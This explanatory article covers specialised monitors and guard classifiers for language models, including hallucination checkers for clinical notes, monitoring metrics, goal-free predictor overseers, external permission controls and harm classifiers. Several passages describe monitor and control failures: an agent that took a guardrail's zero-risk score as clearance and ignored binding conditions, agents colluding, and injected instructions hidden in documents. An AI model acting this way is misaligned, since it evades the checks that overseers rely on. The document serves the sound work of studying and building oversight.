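# Specialised AI for monitoring and correcting general-purpose language models

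## What a specialised monitor is and how it is judged

Developers build general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to do many tasks. These models state falsehoods fluently, produce text that helps people do harm, manipulate users and, when they can operate other software, go beyond their instructions. One response is to add another AI system, called a monitor, that observes the model's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions and reports or stops these faults. Many monitors are specialised, meaning that their builders have restricted their task, knowledge, permitted actions or form of output. Others are general-purpose models prompted to give a grade or a label. Researchers call these LLM (large language model) judges, and a specialised system may contain one.

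### One invented drug, from detection to repair

Many clinics use AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a draft clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. In one consultation, the patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note's medication list instead has nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody mentioned. Those scribes had no patient record to work from. Suppose a hospital assistant that does have the record puts the same drug into a discharge summary.

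Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a checker that could catch it. A language model breaks the summary into single claims, such as "the patient takes nifedipine". The system has already broken the patient's clinical notes into facts in the same way and stored them in a searchable database. It retrieves the facts most relevant to each claim, up to 50 in the best set-ups, and an LLM judge compares the claim with them. The judge returns one of three labels: Supported, Not Supported (the record contradicts the claim or supports only part of it) or Not Addressed (the record contains nothing about the claim).

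The nifedipine claim should be labelled Not Addressed, which does not prove it false. It may be a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or that the source does not support. But a doctor may also have started the drug that morning, before anyone updated the record. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the possibilities with a four-grade scale: explicit support, indirect support, no support and contradiction. The nifedipine claim would be graded a contradiction only if the record contained something incompatible with it, such as a note that the patient had stopped taking the drug a year ago.

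Finding the cause takes other evidence. Similar names may have confused the software in the audit by Fox and colleagues, where Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. Another possible cause is that somebody mentioned a drug without giving it. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a study of calls about heart-attack patients, raters found several drugs listed as given when the referring doctor had only considered them or had them ready. A model may also have all the right information and reason badly from it. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites one study that tied more than 64% of hallucinations to limits in reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge, but it warns against relying on a single dataset. If poor reasoning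 is the cause, training the model on more medical text may not help.

Some causes of error become visible only across many cases. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one model for discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. The model occasionally omits a detail in each task, but too rarely to show a pattern within any one of them. When the hospital pools the cases from all three tasks, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it adds a step that shortens the input. The example concerns missing facts, but pooling would also work for invented ones.

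Correction then means fixing both the sentence and whatever produced it. To fix the sentence, someone can delete nifedipine from the summary, or the software can reject the draft and request another before a clinician reads it. Fixing the cause may require more drastic changes. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the source record. The developers tightened the prompts, then required nurses to check and confirm every note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they removed the model from that step, and the software now displays the recorded vital signs directly.

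Estimates of how common such errors are vary considerably. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure of some kind in 31.3% of notes. Ontario's auditor general found that 12 of 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). The province's minister objected that these were procurement tests, not real visits, as Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reported. Gefen's *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (2026) describes a real patient whose medical letter listed a drug she had never taken. By contrast, *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) cross-checked every drug, dose and clinical value in five AI-written letters to insurers and found none invented. That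 sample is small, and the models worked from a tidy written scenario, which is easier than a recorded conversation.

### Models and the systems built on them

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The model is the trained network alone. A general-purpose system is what a company or hospital builds around that network, such as standing instructions, document search, filters, a user interface and connections to other software. If the model can call tools or run code to carry out a task over many steps, the system is an agent.

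The difference matters when tracing a fault, which may lie in the system and not in the model. Fox and colleagues found 53 cases in which a note dropped the diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. All 53 came from a single product and occurred in both of its note templates, so the researchers attribute the fault to that product's note format. Kellogg and colleagues advise hospitals to try changing prompts, tools and document search before anyone alters the model. Hospitals may have little choice, since they often cannot inspect the model. None of the three scribe vendors supplied even a version number, so buyers may not learn that the underlying model has changed.

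### Four senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in its task, like the older hospital models that only predict sepsis. It can also be narrow in its knowledge. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that uses no language model in its verification step. It reduces each claim to an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, then applies fixed numerical, temporal and logical tests against the patient's record, so an auditor can trace every verdict to a rule. The rules do not cover rare specialities, where an LLM judge is more flexible but more expensive and harder to audit.

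Monitors also differ in the actions they are permitted to take. One may only write a report for a nurse, while another may delete a sentence, block a message or cancel an order. The form of a monitor's output can be restricted too. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, contrasts conventional models, which return a preset class or a probability, with language models, whose free text can change with the wording of the prompt. A decision model returns only a choice from a fixed set and a confidence in that choice.

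A monitor can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. A small classifier that screens every message to a chatbot has one task, little knowledge and two possible outputs, but if it can block messages, it has real power over users. A system trained on the whole medical literature that can only return a number between 0 and 1 has broad knowledge but can do almost nothing. The *VeriFact* checker uses Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model without extra medical training, as its judge. The same model wrote the AI summaries that the checker was tested on. The system is specialised through its instructions, the facts it retrieves and its three labels. The cost of a monitor depends mostly on its size, and the damage a faulty one can do depends mostly on its permitted actions, so readers can't judge either from the word "narrow" unless they know which sense is meant.

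### Where a monitor can stand

A monitor that checks the prompt has only the user's request and any attached documents, because the model has not yet produced anything. Developers often use a guard model, a monitor trained to label prompts and responses as allowed or forbidden under a written policy. Checking the prompt can stop a request for a forbidden recipe, but it can't prevent the nifedipine problem, because the request for a summary was proper.

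A monitor that reads the response can see which drug it names, but without the patient's record to compare, it can only judge whether a blood-pressure drug is plausible for this patient. Chung and colleagues found that the number of retrieved facts affected their checker's agreement with doctors more than any other setting they varied. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware could handle.

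A monitor can read a model's **internal activations**, the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers, and it may pick up signs of a fault that do not appear in the text. A probe needs access to the inside of the model, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. A raised score also does not, on its own, identify the faulty line.

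A monitor can check a proposed action before the assistant carries it out. If the assistant could also order medication, a monitor could hold the order before it reached the pharmacy. It would have access to the exact command, the patient's identity and the assistant's permissions. It might not have the reason for the order, so it could miss a well-formed order that was wrong.

A monitor can check the **stored record** of what the system did. Logs cover many cases and sometimes include what happened afterwards, so the pooling that Kellogg and colleagues propose takes place at this stage. These checks come too late to protect the first patient, but NIST, the US standards institute, calls such monitoring after release crucial because AI systems vary in ways that nobody can fully predict beforehand.

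Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that input filters, output filters and tracking after release are all in use. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this approach defence in depth, in which developers combine several safeguards to limit the damage when one fails.

### What would reveal each kind of fault

The right position for a monitor depends on the fault it is meant to detect, as does the chance of being sure that the fault is present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places reliability problems and loss of control under malfunctions, manipulation under malicious use, and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks. Sorting problems by the evidence that would expose them is more useful to someone building a monitor.

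| Problem | Evidence that would reveal it | Can anyone check that evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | A source to compare: patient record, transcript, cited document | Yes, where a source exists and is itself correct and complete |
| Harmful content | The text, read against a written policy | Mostly; borderline cases turn on the user's purpose, which the text may not show |
| Harm to the user, such as manipulation or dependence | The course of many conversations, and the user's life afterwards | Seldom; the effects fall outside the logs, and nobody knows what the user would otherwise have done |
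| Unauthorised actions | A log of commands, set against instructions and permissions | Yes, if the log is complete and the instructions were clear |
| Degraded reasoning | Repeated scores on tasks with known answers; error reports pooled across tasks | Partly; live work rarely comes with an answer key |

Even the first row is less reliable than it looks. Chung and colleagues' checker treats the patient's record as the truth, although records contain old misdiagnoses and outdated text that staff have copied forward. It also checks only the claims in the summary, so it would miss the omission of a severe penicillin allergy. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified failures in the audit by Fox and colleagues, and 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits they cite.

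### Measuring a monitor

In this made-up example, 10 out of 100 hospital summaries contain an invented drug. A monitor gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, which is its stated confidence that the summary is faulty. Only four scores are possible, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Monitor's score | Faulty summaries | Faultless summaries | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
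| 0.6 | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 21 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 60 | 2% |
| All | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Someone must first choose a **threshold**, the score at which the monitor raises a flag. With the threshold at 0.6, the monitor flags 8 of the 10 faulty summaries and 9 of the 90 faultless ones. Its **detection rate**, the share of real faults that it flags, is 80%. Its **false-positive rate**, the share of faultless cases that it flags, is 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false-positive rate to about 1% and the detection rate to 50%. Lowering it to 0.3 raises the detection rate to 90% and the false-positive rate to about 33%. A hospital might accept that many false positives if each flag takes ten seconds of a nurse's time, but not if each one delays a discharge.

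**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the monitor's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate, and the area under it is the probability that a random faulty case scores above a random faultless one, with ties counted as half. The table allows 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. Counting one for each pair in which the faulty summary scores higher and half for each tie gives 803, so the AUROC is 803/900, or 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

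**Calibration** is how closely the monitor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This monitor is tolerably calibrated at 0.9, where 83% of the summaries are faulty, but badly overconfident at 0.6, where 27% are. Halving every score would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.89, because the order of the cases would stay the same. A nurse who reads 0.6 as "more likely than not" needs good calibration, which a high AUROC does not guarantee.

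Medical papers often call the detection rate recall or sensitivity, and report it beside precision, the share of flags that are correct. At the 0.6 threshold, precision is 8 out of 17, or 47%. Ye and colleagues report 90.9% recall and 76.5% precision for contradictions, on 1,103 sentences from the summaries of 50 patients. Another part of their system had generated the errors, so the result may not carry over to errors that arise naturally. Natural errors are also rare, which by itself lowers precision. Fox and colleagues cite one large annotation in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences.

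All these measures need a set of correct labels, and experts do not always agree on them. In Chung and colleagues' test, three clinicians labelled each claim. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims from AI-written summaries, but on only 34.0% of those that at least one of them had labelled Not Supported. Part of that drop arises because the smaller group excludes every claim that all three judged supported, but disputed claims are also the ones on which a monitor has to prove useful.

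Fox and colleagues measured how much the answer key depends on the reviewer's instructions. They had a reviewing model judge 1,295 candidate errors proposed by an AI model twice, changing only the instruction. The reviewer upheld 9.3% of the candidates when told to refute any that it defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. If the model that proposed the errors is treated as a monitor, these percentages are its precision under each answer key.

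## The proposals for a separate, narrower overseer

Advocates of a separate, narrower overseer give four reasons for building one. Some argue that a system without goals is safer to put in charge than another agent. Others argue that engineers can write down exactly what a narrow system must do and then check that it does it. A control outside the model is also harder for the model to tamper with, and a small checker is cheaper and faster to run than a large one. Advocates often don't distinguish between these arguments, but each requires the overseer to be narrow in a different way.

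| Argument | What it requires of the overseer | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Lower agency | No goals of its own and very few permitted actions | Narrow knowledge, which would weaken its forecasts |
| Specifiability | A task whose correct results someone can write down beforehand | A small model |
| Independence | Separate control, separate evidence and preferably separate training | A narrow task |
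| Cost and speed | A small model and a short output | Freedom from goals |

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an overseer called Scientist AI. The paper describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals and how many actions it can take. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have little drive to pursue goals and few available actions. Its developers would train it to explain observations and estimate probabilities, and would never reward it for making anything happen.

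The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. When an agent proposes an action, the system estimates the probability of various harms and allows or blocks the action according to a risk tolerance that people have set. Bengio and colleagues describe this in words. As a formula, the rule is:

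P(H | a) = Σ P(T) × P(H | a, T), and block action a if P(H | a) > τ

Here H is the harm, T is one theory of the situation, P(T) is the probability of that theory given the data, and τ is the highest risk that people will accept. The sum runs over all the theories.

As an example with made-up figures, suppose the hospital assistant proposes to order nifedipine. The predictor assigns a 90% probability to the theory that a doctor started the drug this morning, which would mean the order carries a 1% risk of serious harm. It assigns 10% to the theory that somebody has confused two patients, which would raise the risk to 40%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, or about 5%, so a limit of 2% would block the order. A predictor that considered only the most likely theory would report a 1% risk and allow the order.

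Forecasts can change the events they predict, as when a published prediction influences an election. To prevent this, a predictor can answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. A guardrail also needs this assumption. Otherwise, it could conclude that a dangerous order to a pharmacy was harmless because the guardrail itself would block it.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to become safer with more computing power, and agents to become more dangerous. The predictor's training objective has a single best solution, the desired probabilities, and more computation should bring the predictor closer to it. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power. With a realistic amount, the probabilities are approximations, and a confident mistake could still fall below the threshold.

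Later work gives a more exact rule. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), ordinary code sends questions to the predictor and applies an explicit safety test to the results. The test compares the action with abstaining from it:

block action a if ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

In this formula, p₁ is the predicted probability of a specific harm if the agent acts, p₀ is the probability if it abstains, and α is the limit. When the difference exceeds α, the system withholds its prediction, which can trigger a safe fallback. The same test covers answers to questions, because answering is also an action.

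Comparing the action with abstention solves a problem with the simpler rule. A patient in intensive care might face a 20% risk of serious harm if the hospital does nothing, and a risk above 2% under any order. A flat limit of 2% would block every order, including one that cut the risk to 15%. Under the newer rule, that order gets a negative score and passes.

The newer rule has its own oddities. Suppose α is ln 2, or about 0.69, so that an action may at most double the odds of harm. Raising a patient's risk from 1% to 2% scores 0.70 and fails, while raising it from 20% to 21% scores only 0.06 and passes, although both actions harm one extra patient per hundred. Small increases can also add up if the system updates its baseline after each step. Ten actions that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.5 would all pass, but together they would multiply the odds by about 58.

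The safety analysis in the same paper also measures danger by what someone could reasonably anticipate from the available information, which may differ from what actually happens. If the patient's record omits an allergy, an honest, well-calibrated predictor can still approve a harmful order. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one part of a larger system and recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of it.

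*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests an existing guardrail, SafePred, and shows another way a forecast can go wrong. In one case, an agent handling an appeal to restore a video planned to file a public dispute, subject to five binding conditions. It first consulted SafePred, which returned a risk score of zero but also advised it to generate a safer next action. The agent treated the forecast of no harm as proof that it had met all the conditions, and went ahead with its original plan.

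This single case does not show how often such mistakes happen. But a score of zero would pass any threshold, so a guardrail with the power to block actions would not have prevented this mistake, and something else had to check the five conditions.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss narrowing AI systems to make them less dangerous. Developers can limit a system's knowledge to one field, restrict its actions or allow it to plan only a short way ahead. Restricting actions is the most useful of these for an overseer, because a monitor that knew only pharmacology would approve a correct dose for the wrong patient, and one that could not look far ahead would miss harms that develop slowly.

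Bengio and colleagues list collusion, along with deception, persuasion and hacking, among the behaviours that would make an uncontrolled AI dangerous. The main attraction of a less agentic overseer is that a predictor with no goals would have no incentive to let another system's harmful action through. However, the absence of goals depends on how people use the predictor as well as how they train it. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn their proposed predictor, Scientist AI, into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. A hospital using such an overseer would therefore need to control who can query it and what other software does with its answers.

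### A task that someone can write down

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By this definition, size and internal complexity don't make a system general, so a model with trillions of parameters is still specialised if users can only ask it for content recommendations.

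Safety engineers write down what a component must do, then test it or prove mathematically that it meets the description. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' central argument is that machine learning has not caught up with this practice and that proper specification requires specialised systems.

The specification for a dose checker, for example, could require it to block any order above the maximum in a given table for the patient's age and weight. Testers can then try doses just above and just below each limit. Nobody could write a comparable specification for an assistant that answers any question, because the specification would have to define a correct answer to every possible request.

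El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that some tasks are hard to specify. People do many things without being able to state the rules they follow, and workplace studies repeatedly find that workers do more than their written instructions prescribe. For systems that are hard to specify, the paper calls for "specified governance", so that at least the rules for how people control the system are explicit.

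This concession matters for monitors because a narrow task can still be impossible to specify. A classifier that only labels messages as manipulative or not has one task and two outputs, but nobody can write down the right label for every message. Even monitors with the same job can differ in how fully they are specified. The rule-based checker described earlier, which compares entities, values and times, is almost fully specified. An LLM judge that labels the same claims as supported or unsupported has no such specification, so its developers can only measure how often it agrees with human reviewers. The argument from specifiability is therefore strong for monitoring doses and permissions, but weak for monitoring manipulation and much harmful content.

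El-Mhamdi and colleagues also reply to common objections to specialisation. Narrow, repetitive work harms people, but they argue that we have no moral duty to protect algorithms from it. Companies can save money by bringing more tasks in-house, but this can spread failures. They cite the 2023 breach of Microsoft's online Exchange service, arguing that Microsoft's cloud services are so closely connected that an intruder may compromise customers who use only some of them.

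The statistical objection is harder to answer. It rests on Stein's paradox, which concerns the best way to estimate three or more separate quantities. The obvious method is to estimate each from its own data. But if the measurements X₁ to Xₚ have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, multiplying each of them by

1 − (p − 2) / (X₁² + … + Xₚ²)

gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. With ten quantities whose true values are all zero, the expected total falls from 10 to 2. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that results like this give some theoretical support for training one general model on all sorts of data.

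Supporters of a narrower overseer reply that the argument for pooling data ignores the cost of computation and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. Pooled data can expose private information, and an attacker who corrupts one source can damage the whole model. Stein's paradox is also about total error, and pooling can make one estimate worse while it improves the total. The paradox therefore does not prove that a general-purpose model will be better at the one task a hospital needs, such as checking discharge summaries, and only a test on that task can show whether it is.

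### A control outside the model

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, approaches oversight through an old problem in economics and law, which is that a person who delegates work usually knows less about it than whoever does it. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user may not know how the agent is making the money, or whether it has given some of the work to other agents.

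Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. AI monitoring is a promising way to handle the speed and scale, since software can check far more actions than human staff can. But using another language model as the monitor is risky, because the user delegates supervision to a system that may be just as hard to understand. Kolt argues that society needs new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to establish who is liable for the harm they cause.

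In October 2026, Microsoft argued for outside control of AI models and offered a product to go with it. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella published an essay on 10 October urging companies to treat AI models like insider threats. An insider has legitimate access and can do damage by mistake or because someone has compromised them. According to Asianet Newsable's *Satya Nadella*, Nadella traces the remedy to a 1970s information-security principle that whatever limits a program's permissions must be out of that program's reach.

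Microsoft announced new security tools on 19 October, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. They include Guardian Agents, which supervise other AI agents. Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice-president, stated the principle in a company post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority."

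The system first uses sensors on a company's devices, networks and cloud services to find the agents that staff are using. It gives each agent an identity and a set of permissions, then estimates the risk of what the agent is trying to do. If the risk rises, the system can reduce the agent's permissions, block an operation, ask a person for approval or isolate the agent. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) adds that permissions can expire when a task ends and that an agent cannot obtain authority that its user lacks. People keep control over objectives and consequential decisions.

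The argument from independence is strongest for permissions. If the hospital's assistant has no authority to order drugs, and the pharmacy software enforces that rule, the assistant cannot persuade the software to make an exception. This protection requires no AI. But permissions cannot stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent with appropriate access that encounters a malicious instruction hidden in an outside document. Recognising that kind of misuse takes judgement, for which Microsoft relies on more AI.

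Nadella's own essay contains a good objection to this. He warns against "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another, as Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* reported. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, also wrote that frontier models cannot be trusted, whatever their origin, and that agents will collude to reach their objectives. If she is right, customers should not simply trust a Guardian Agent either. Microsoft's answer is to surround the AI with fixed rules, independent evidence and limits on what it can reach. Nadella also recommends checking important decisions with different models, although he accepts that this cannot remove every risk.

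None of this requires the monitor to be narrow. A general-purpose model from another developer, with its own access to the logs, may be more independent than a small monitor built from the model it supervises. Chung and colleagues' specialised checker, for instance, judged summaries that its own underlying model had written. Guardian Agents have a narrow task, but they draw on information from across a company and can shut down other agents, so an attacker who took control of one could do serious damage. The warning from El-Mhamdi and colleagues about closely connected services also applies to them.

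Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the argument. It tells customers that the new tools build on their existing investment in its Microsoft 365 E7 subscription. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that a TechCrunch writer called the approach self-serving, because Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, builds its own models and wants companies to buy its security tools instead of the AI developers' own. The case for putting controls outside the model is sound whoever profits from it, but independent testing is needed to establish whether Guardian Agents detect enough real faults without too many false alarms.

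### A quick check on every action

Alex Atallah co-founded OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers access to models from many suppliers. He argues for narrow decision models that check tool calls, the structured commands that agents send to other software. If an agent ordered 30 mg of nifedipine for a named patient, for example, a decision model could return "allow", "block" or "ask a person". Atallah has a commercial interest in the proposal, since every check could be another paid request to a model.

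A small model is appealing because it can check an agent's actions quickly. In a hypothetical task with 200 tool calls, a small model that takes a tenth of a second per check would add 20 seconds, while a general-purpose judge that takes five seconds would add almost 17 minutes. With the slower judge, developers might check only a sample of the calls and could miss a harmful one.

Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms, even if each check is fast. Suppose the decision model wrongly flags 1% of proper calls and its mistakes are independent. A faultless task with 200 calls then has only a 13% chance of finishing without an interruption. To raise that chance to 90%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.05%, or one proper call in 1,900.

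A fixed set of outputs gives some protection against attack. Malicious text inside a command might cause the decision model to output "allow" wrongly, but it cannot make the model send an email or delete a file, because the model has no other permitted actions. But the model gives no reasons, so a nurse who receives a flagged order has to work out what is wrong with it.

Small size also conflicts with the broad knowledge that Bengio and colleagues want in a predictor. A small model can learn to recognise a dose above the maximum, but it is less likely to predict that an ordinary dose will harm a particular patient, which takes more medical knowledge and much of the patient's history. A developer could check every call with the small model and send only the doubtful ones to a larger system. This depends on the small model being well calibrated, because a harmful order that it confidently allows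 never reaches the larger system.

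## Classifiers that screen conversations for harm

To screen conversations for harm, developers often use the guard models introduced earlier, which apply a written policy to prompts and replies.

### How developers make a guard

The developer starts with a written policy, usually a list of forbidden categories such as self-harm, hate speech and cyberattacks, with a definition of each. People or other AI models then label a large set of prompts and replies as safe or unsafe and assign the unsafe ones to categories. Finally, the developer fine-tunes an existing language model, which means continuing its training on the labelled examples until it usually produces the right label.

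A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After a guard reads a conversation, its next word should be "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as its score. If the score reaches the threshold, the surrounding software blocks the message or replaces it with a refusal.

Meta released Llama Guard, an early model of this kind, in 2023. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested several of its successors and rivals: Llama Guard 3 and 4, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, Nvidia's NemoGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and WildGuard. These models range from 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

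Labelled examples are scarce when the policy is unusual. A bank may want its chatbot to refuse questions outside its subject, but no public dataset covers that bank's subject. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a JPMorgan study, used three language models to generate the missing examples. The first writes rule-breaking queries from the written rule and some real, harmless queries. The second receives a real query and an invented one, guesses which is invented and explains its guess. The third rewrites the first model's instructions to remove whatever gave the invented query away, and the cycle repeats until further changes make little difference. The researchers then trained a one-billion-parameter guard model on the real harmless queries and the invented forbidden ones.

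They tested it on real queries that people had labelled, and reported the results as F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

The hospital monitor described earlier made 8 correct flags, 9 false alarms and 2 misses at its 0.6 threshold, so its F1 is 16/27, or 59%. **Macro-F1** is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

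The small guard reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on attempts to make a chatbot abandon its instructions, against 0.73 for GPT-5.2, a far larger general-purpose model prompted to do the same job. On off-topic questions, the guard scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45. However, the guard classified only 76% of the 200 queries in this test correctly, while passing every query would have been right 77% of the time, because 154 were harmless. The guard caught some off-topic questions but wrongly flagged about as many harmless ones. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

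A guard made this way has learned one policy, so the bank would have to generate new examples and retrain it whenever the rule changed. Other guards take the policy as input, so the operator can change the rules by editing a document. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has a version with 20 billion parameters, reads the policy along with the message and reasons about whether the message breaks it. This makes each check slower, because the model has to process the whole policy and write out its reasoning every time.

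### One guard or several specialists

A single guard has to apply very different rules. For example, an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission has done something wrong, but nothing in the command is hateful or violent. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that training one model on all these rules blurs the boundaries between them.

To test this, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 prompts, conversations and agent records from nine existing datasets, relabelled under one list of 15 unsafe categories. More than a third of the unsafe examples fall into several categories. People decided only 12,327 of the labels, or 38%, although the researchers call the collection human-annotated. For the rest, they accepted the verdict and categories that three commercial models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all agreed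 on, so any errors the three models shared are also in the benchmark.

In RouteGuard, a router model reads the conversation and picks the relevant areas from a list of five. A specialist guard for each of those areas then checks for violations, and the system reports all that are found. If the router picks no area, the conversation passes as safe without a specialist check.

Mo and colleagues compared their 0.6-billion-parameter specialists with single guards they had trained on all 15 categories. The scores are macro-F1, in per cent, over the categories in each area.

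| Area | Specialist (0.6 billion) | Single guard (0.6 billion) | Single guard (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

The case for specialists is strong in agent safety, where a small specialist beats a single guard model 13 times its size by 11 points. The case is weak in other areas, and in two of them the large single guard does better. This fits the argument about unlike threats, since breaking an agent's instructions has less in common with hate speech or violence than those two have with each other.

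Most of the advantage disappears when the router and specialists work together. On new examples from the same sources, the largest version of RouteGuard scored 71.0 for naming the categories, and the best single guard scored 70.5. The router is probably part of the reason, because a specialist can only help if the router selects it. With a small router and the same five specialists, the score fell to 67.8. Ordinary training on the right policy made a much bigger difference than routing. Mo and colleagues raised the score of the best single guard, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, from 26.6 to 70.5 by training it on their categories.

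They also held back two whole datasets to test the systems on unfamiliar sources. RouteGuard had a clearer lead here on **micro-F1**, which pools the decisions for all categories and so gives common ones more weight. It scored 53.0, against 46.4 for the best single guard. But the two were nearly level at detecting whether something was unsafe at all, at 66.3 and 66.1. Both also lost more than half of their macro-F1, so operators should not rely on a guard's published category scores if their users write differently from the people in its training data.

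Specialists may be most useful when a new threat appears, because the developer can train one new specialist and leave the others alone. Only the router has to be retrained, on a sample from every area. When Mo and colleagues trained single guards on one new area after another, the guards got worse at naming categories overall. This comparison may favour RouteGuard, because its router was retrained on old examples at each step and the paper does not describe doing the same for the single guards.

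### Harm inside professional work

A harmful request can be one sentence in a long and otherwise proper task. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) collects 275 such tasks from nine sectors of the US economy. In one, the user asks for a guide to help pharmacy staff calculate how long a supply of an expensive medicine will last, and adds that staff should fill prescriptions for expensive medicines first. In another, a lawyer asks for a memo that plays down a company's privacy violations so that the firm can keep its business. *SafePro*'s instructions are about seven times as long as those in the longest comparable benchmark.

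Guard models did badly. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories, detected 10.9% of the harmful instructions, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which reads a policy, detected 50.5%. General-purpose models did much better when Zhou and colleagues asked them whether an instruction had a clear unsafe intent. Gemini 3 Flash detected 73%, GPT-5-mini 82% and Claude Haiku 4.5 92%, and each wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the original, harmless versions of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues give no false-positive rates for the two guard models, but even a rate of zero would not make up for missing about half of the harmful tasks or more.

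Guards miss some harmful requests partly because they lack domain knowledge. The pharmacy request contains no alarming words, so a reader has to know that a pharmacy should not rank patients by the price of their medicine. Detection also varied widely by sector, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to gaps in the guards' knowledge. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 83% of the harmful tasks in the information sector but 30% of those in government, and Qwen3Guard caught none of the 31 in manufacturing. Each sector had only 22 to 43 tasks, so some of this variation is chance.

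A model may also miss harm because its prompt does not define what counts as harmful. When Zhou and colleagues added definitions of the harm categories to the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate rose from 73% to 91%, so it could evidently recognise the violations but needed the policy. But gpt-oss-safeguard had a similar policy and still missed half of the tasks, so a good policy is not enough for a model that cannot recognise a violation in an unfamiliar profession. The two guards differ in size as well as in how they receive their rules, so the test does not show how much of the gap between them comes from reading a policy.

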